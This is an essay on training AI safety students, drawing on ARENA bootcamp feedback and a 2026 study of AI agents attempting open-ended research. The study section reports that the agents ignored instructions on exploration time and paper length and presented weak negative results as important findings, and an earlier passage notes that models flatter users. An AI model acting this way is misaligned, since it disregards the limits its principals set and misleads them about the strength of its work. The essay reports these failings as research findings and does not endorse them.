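Short programmes tend to cut writing because it comes last. ARENA's final week covers both the project and career advice, and several people asked for longer projects. Nanda tells beginners to leave writing until they have finished a few small projects, so a two-week bootcamp can reasonably skip it. That reason does not apply to a student group that meets all year. Its members could start with a private document shared with friends, as Nanda recommends for anyone who finds publishing intimidating. They could also include negative results, since he would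 rather read a well-analysed negative result than a weakly supported positive one.

### What researchers know but have not published

Several ARENA participants said they learned most about the wider field from conversations over lunch and dinner. One said the most useful thing they gained was ideas from these conversations and a sense of what people in the field considered important. The course takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office it shares with other researchers, and 21 of the 26 participants gave the value of being there the highest rating.

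Students who rely on published papers can easily spend months on a topic that researchers are leaving. In 2025 Nanda warned newcomers about one such topic, small refinements to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's activations into separate features. He thought the field had produced too many papers on these refinements. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he later described how his team had moved from trying to reverse engineer whole models to working on practical safety problems that they can test on today's systems. A reading list from before that change would direct students towards the older goal.

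ARENA's material also risks becoming outdated. The organisers say that methods can become obsolete within months, and one participant asked whether the course should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability now that companies' priorities are changing.

A longer course on a campus far from any research centre would barely narrow this gap, because it comes from a lack of contact with researchers. Groups could ask a working researcher to review their syllabus once a term and cross out whatever the field has abandoned, which would take the researcher less than an hour. Members should still ask why each item was crossed out, because researchers can also be influenced by fashion.

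### Judging one's own understanding

ARENA's participants gave themselves a final rating of 7.3 in evaluations, the highest of the three subjects in the table. They also had more trouble telling whether their work was on track during the evaluations week. Their estimates of how long self-study would take suggest that evaluations may be easier to learn. But they may also have rated themselves highest in evaluations because their mistakes were harder to see.

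Groups can measure overconfidence by having members attach a probability to each prediction before they run an experiment. The Brier score then gives the average penalty:

penalty for one prediction = (stated probability − outcome)²

The penalty for each prediction is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it does not. Suppose a student says "90%" ten times and is right six times. The average penalty is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. The student was overconfident and would have scored better by saying "50%" every time, which gives 0.25, or "60%", which matches how often the student was right and gives 0.24.

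Nanda recommends a quicker check for individual methods. Students give a language model a good survey of the field, describe a method in their own words, and ask for corrections until they get everything right. He suggests presenting the description as someone else's, because models tend to flatter the user.

A programme of any length can include either exercise, so the gap comes mainly from formats where the only feedback is passing a test. But ten predictions are too few for a precise score, and a group would need at least a term to see whether a member was improving.

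### What changes when agents write the code

ARENA was designing its exercises long before AI agents could complete a whole programming task. In a reply to the sprint proposal, a former participant who posts as "sturb" argues that the course mainly teaches technical skills that agents are taking over. Sturb says the problem-solving practice did not noticeably improve their own research, where the hard parts are taste, experimental design and asking the right questions. Sturb thinks most of the really valuable content would fit into a week.

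In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this division of skills. They gave each of the central questions from two unpublished conference papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and separate credit for computing power. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agent wrote.

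The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and dense writing. They rated originality higher, giving one paper 3 out of 4 and the other 2.

The agents' failures closely match the gaps that coding courses leave:

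- **Experimental design.** The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, then rejected them after tests on small datasets, some of them artificial. They presented these weak negative results as important findings.
- **Knowing when to give up.** Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards.
- **Using time and money.** Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model credit unspent, although their papers had not met their own standard.
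- **Following the rules.** Both ignored instructions on how long to explore and how long the paper should be.

The study did not test whether agents can choose a good question, because the researchers supplied the questions. It also covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so these results may soon be out of date.

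If the pattern holds, coding will take up less of a project and judgement more. Suppose coding takes a share c of the time and an agent makes it s times faster:

new project time = (1 − c) + c / s

If 60% of a ten-day project becomes five times faster (c = 0.6, s = 5), the project takes 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52 of the original time, or 5.2 days. The remaining work still takes four days, so its share rises from 40% to 77%. The student could try almost twice as many questions in the same time, which would help with the skill that takes longest to learn. Nanda saw something similar in 2025, when he thought the people he mentored had become strikingly better within six months, largely because of better language models.

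With coding agents, people also get wrong results faster, and someone who has never written a training loop will find it hard to notice that an agent has tested a model on its training data. sturb agrees that the underlying knowledge still matters. A student group should therefore keep the exercises that teach people to recognise a wrong result, such as building a transformer and scoring attention heads on a pattern with a known answer, but it could cut some of the typing around them. ARENA's participants seem to want this kind of change, since they often asked for new material on working with coding agents.

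AI reviewers could also help students practise responding to criticism. In the experiment, they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and across dozens of rounds they never recommended accepting a paper. The agents whose papers were under review mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. A group could ask an AI system to review a member's draft and require the member to answer at least one objection by running a new experiment.
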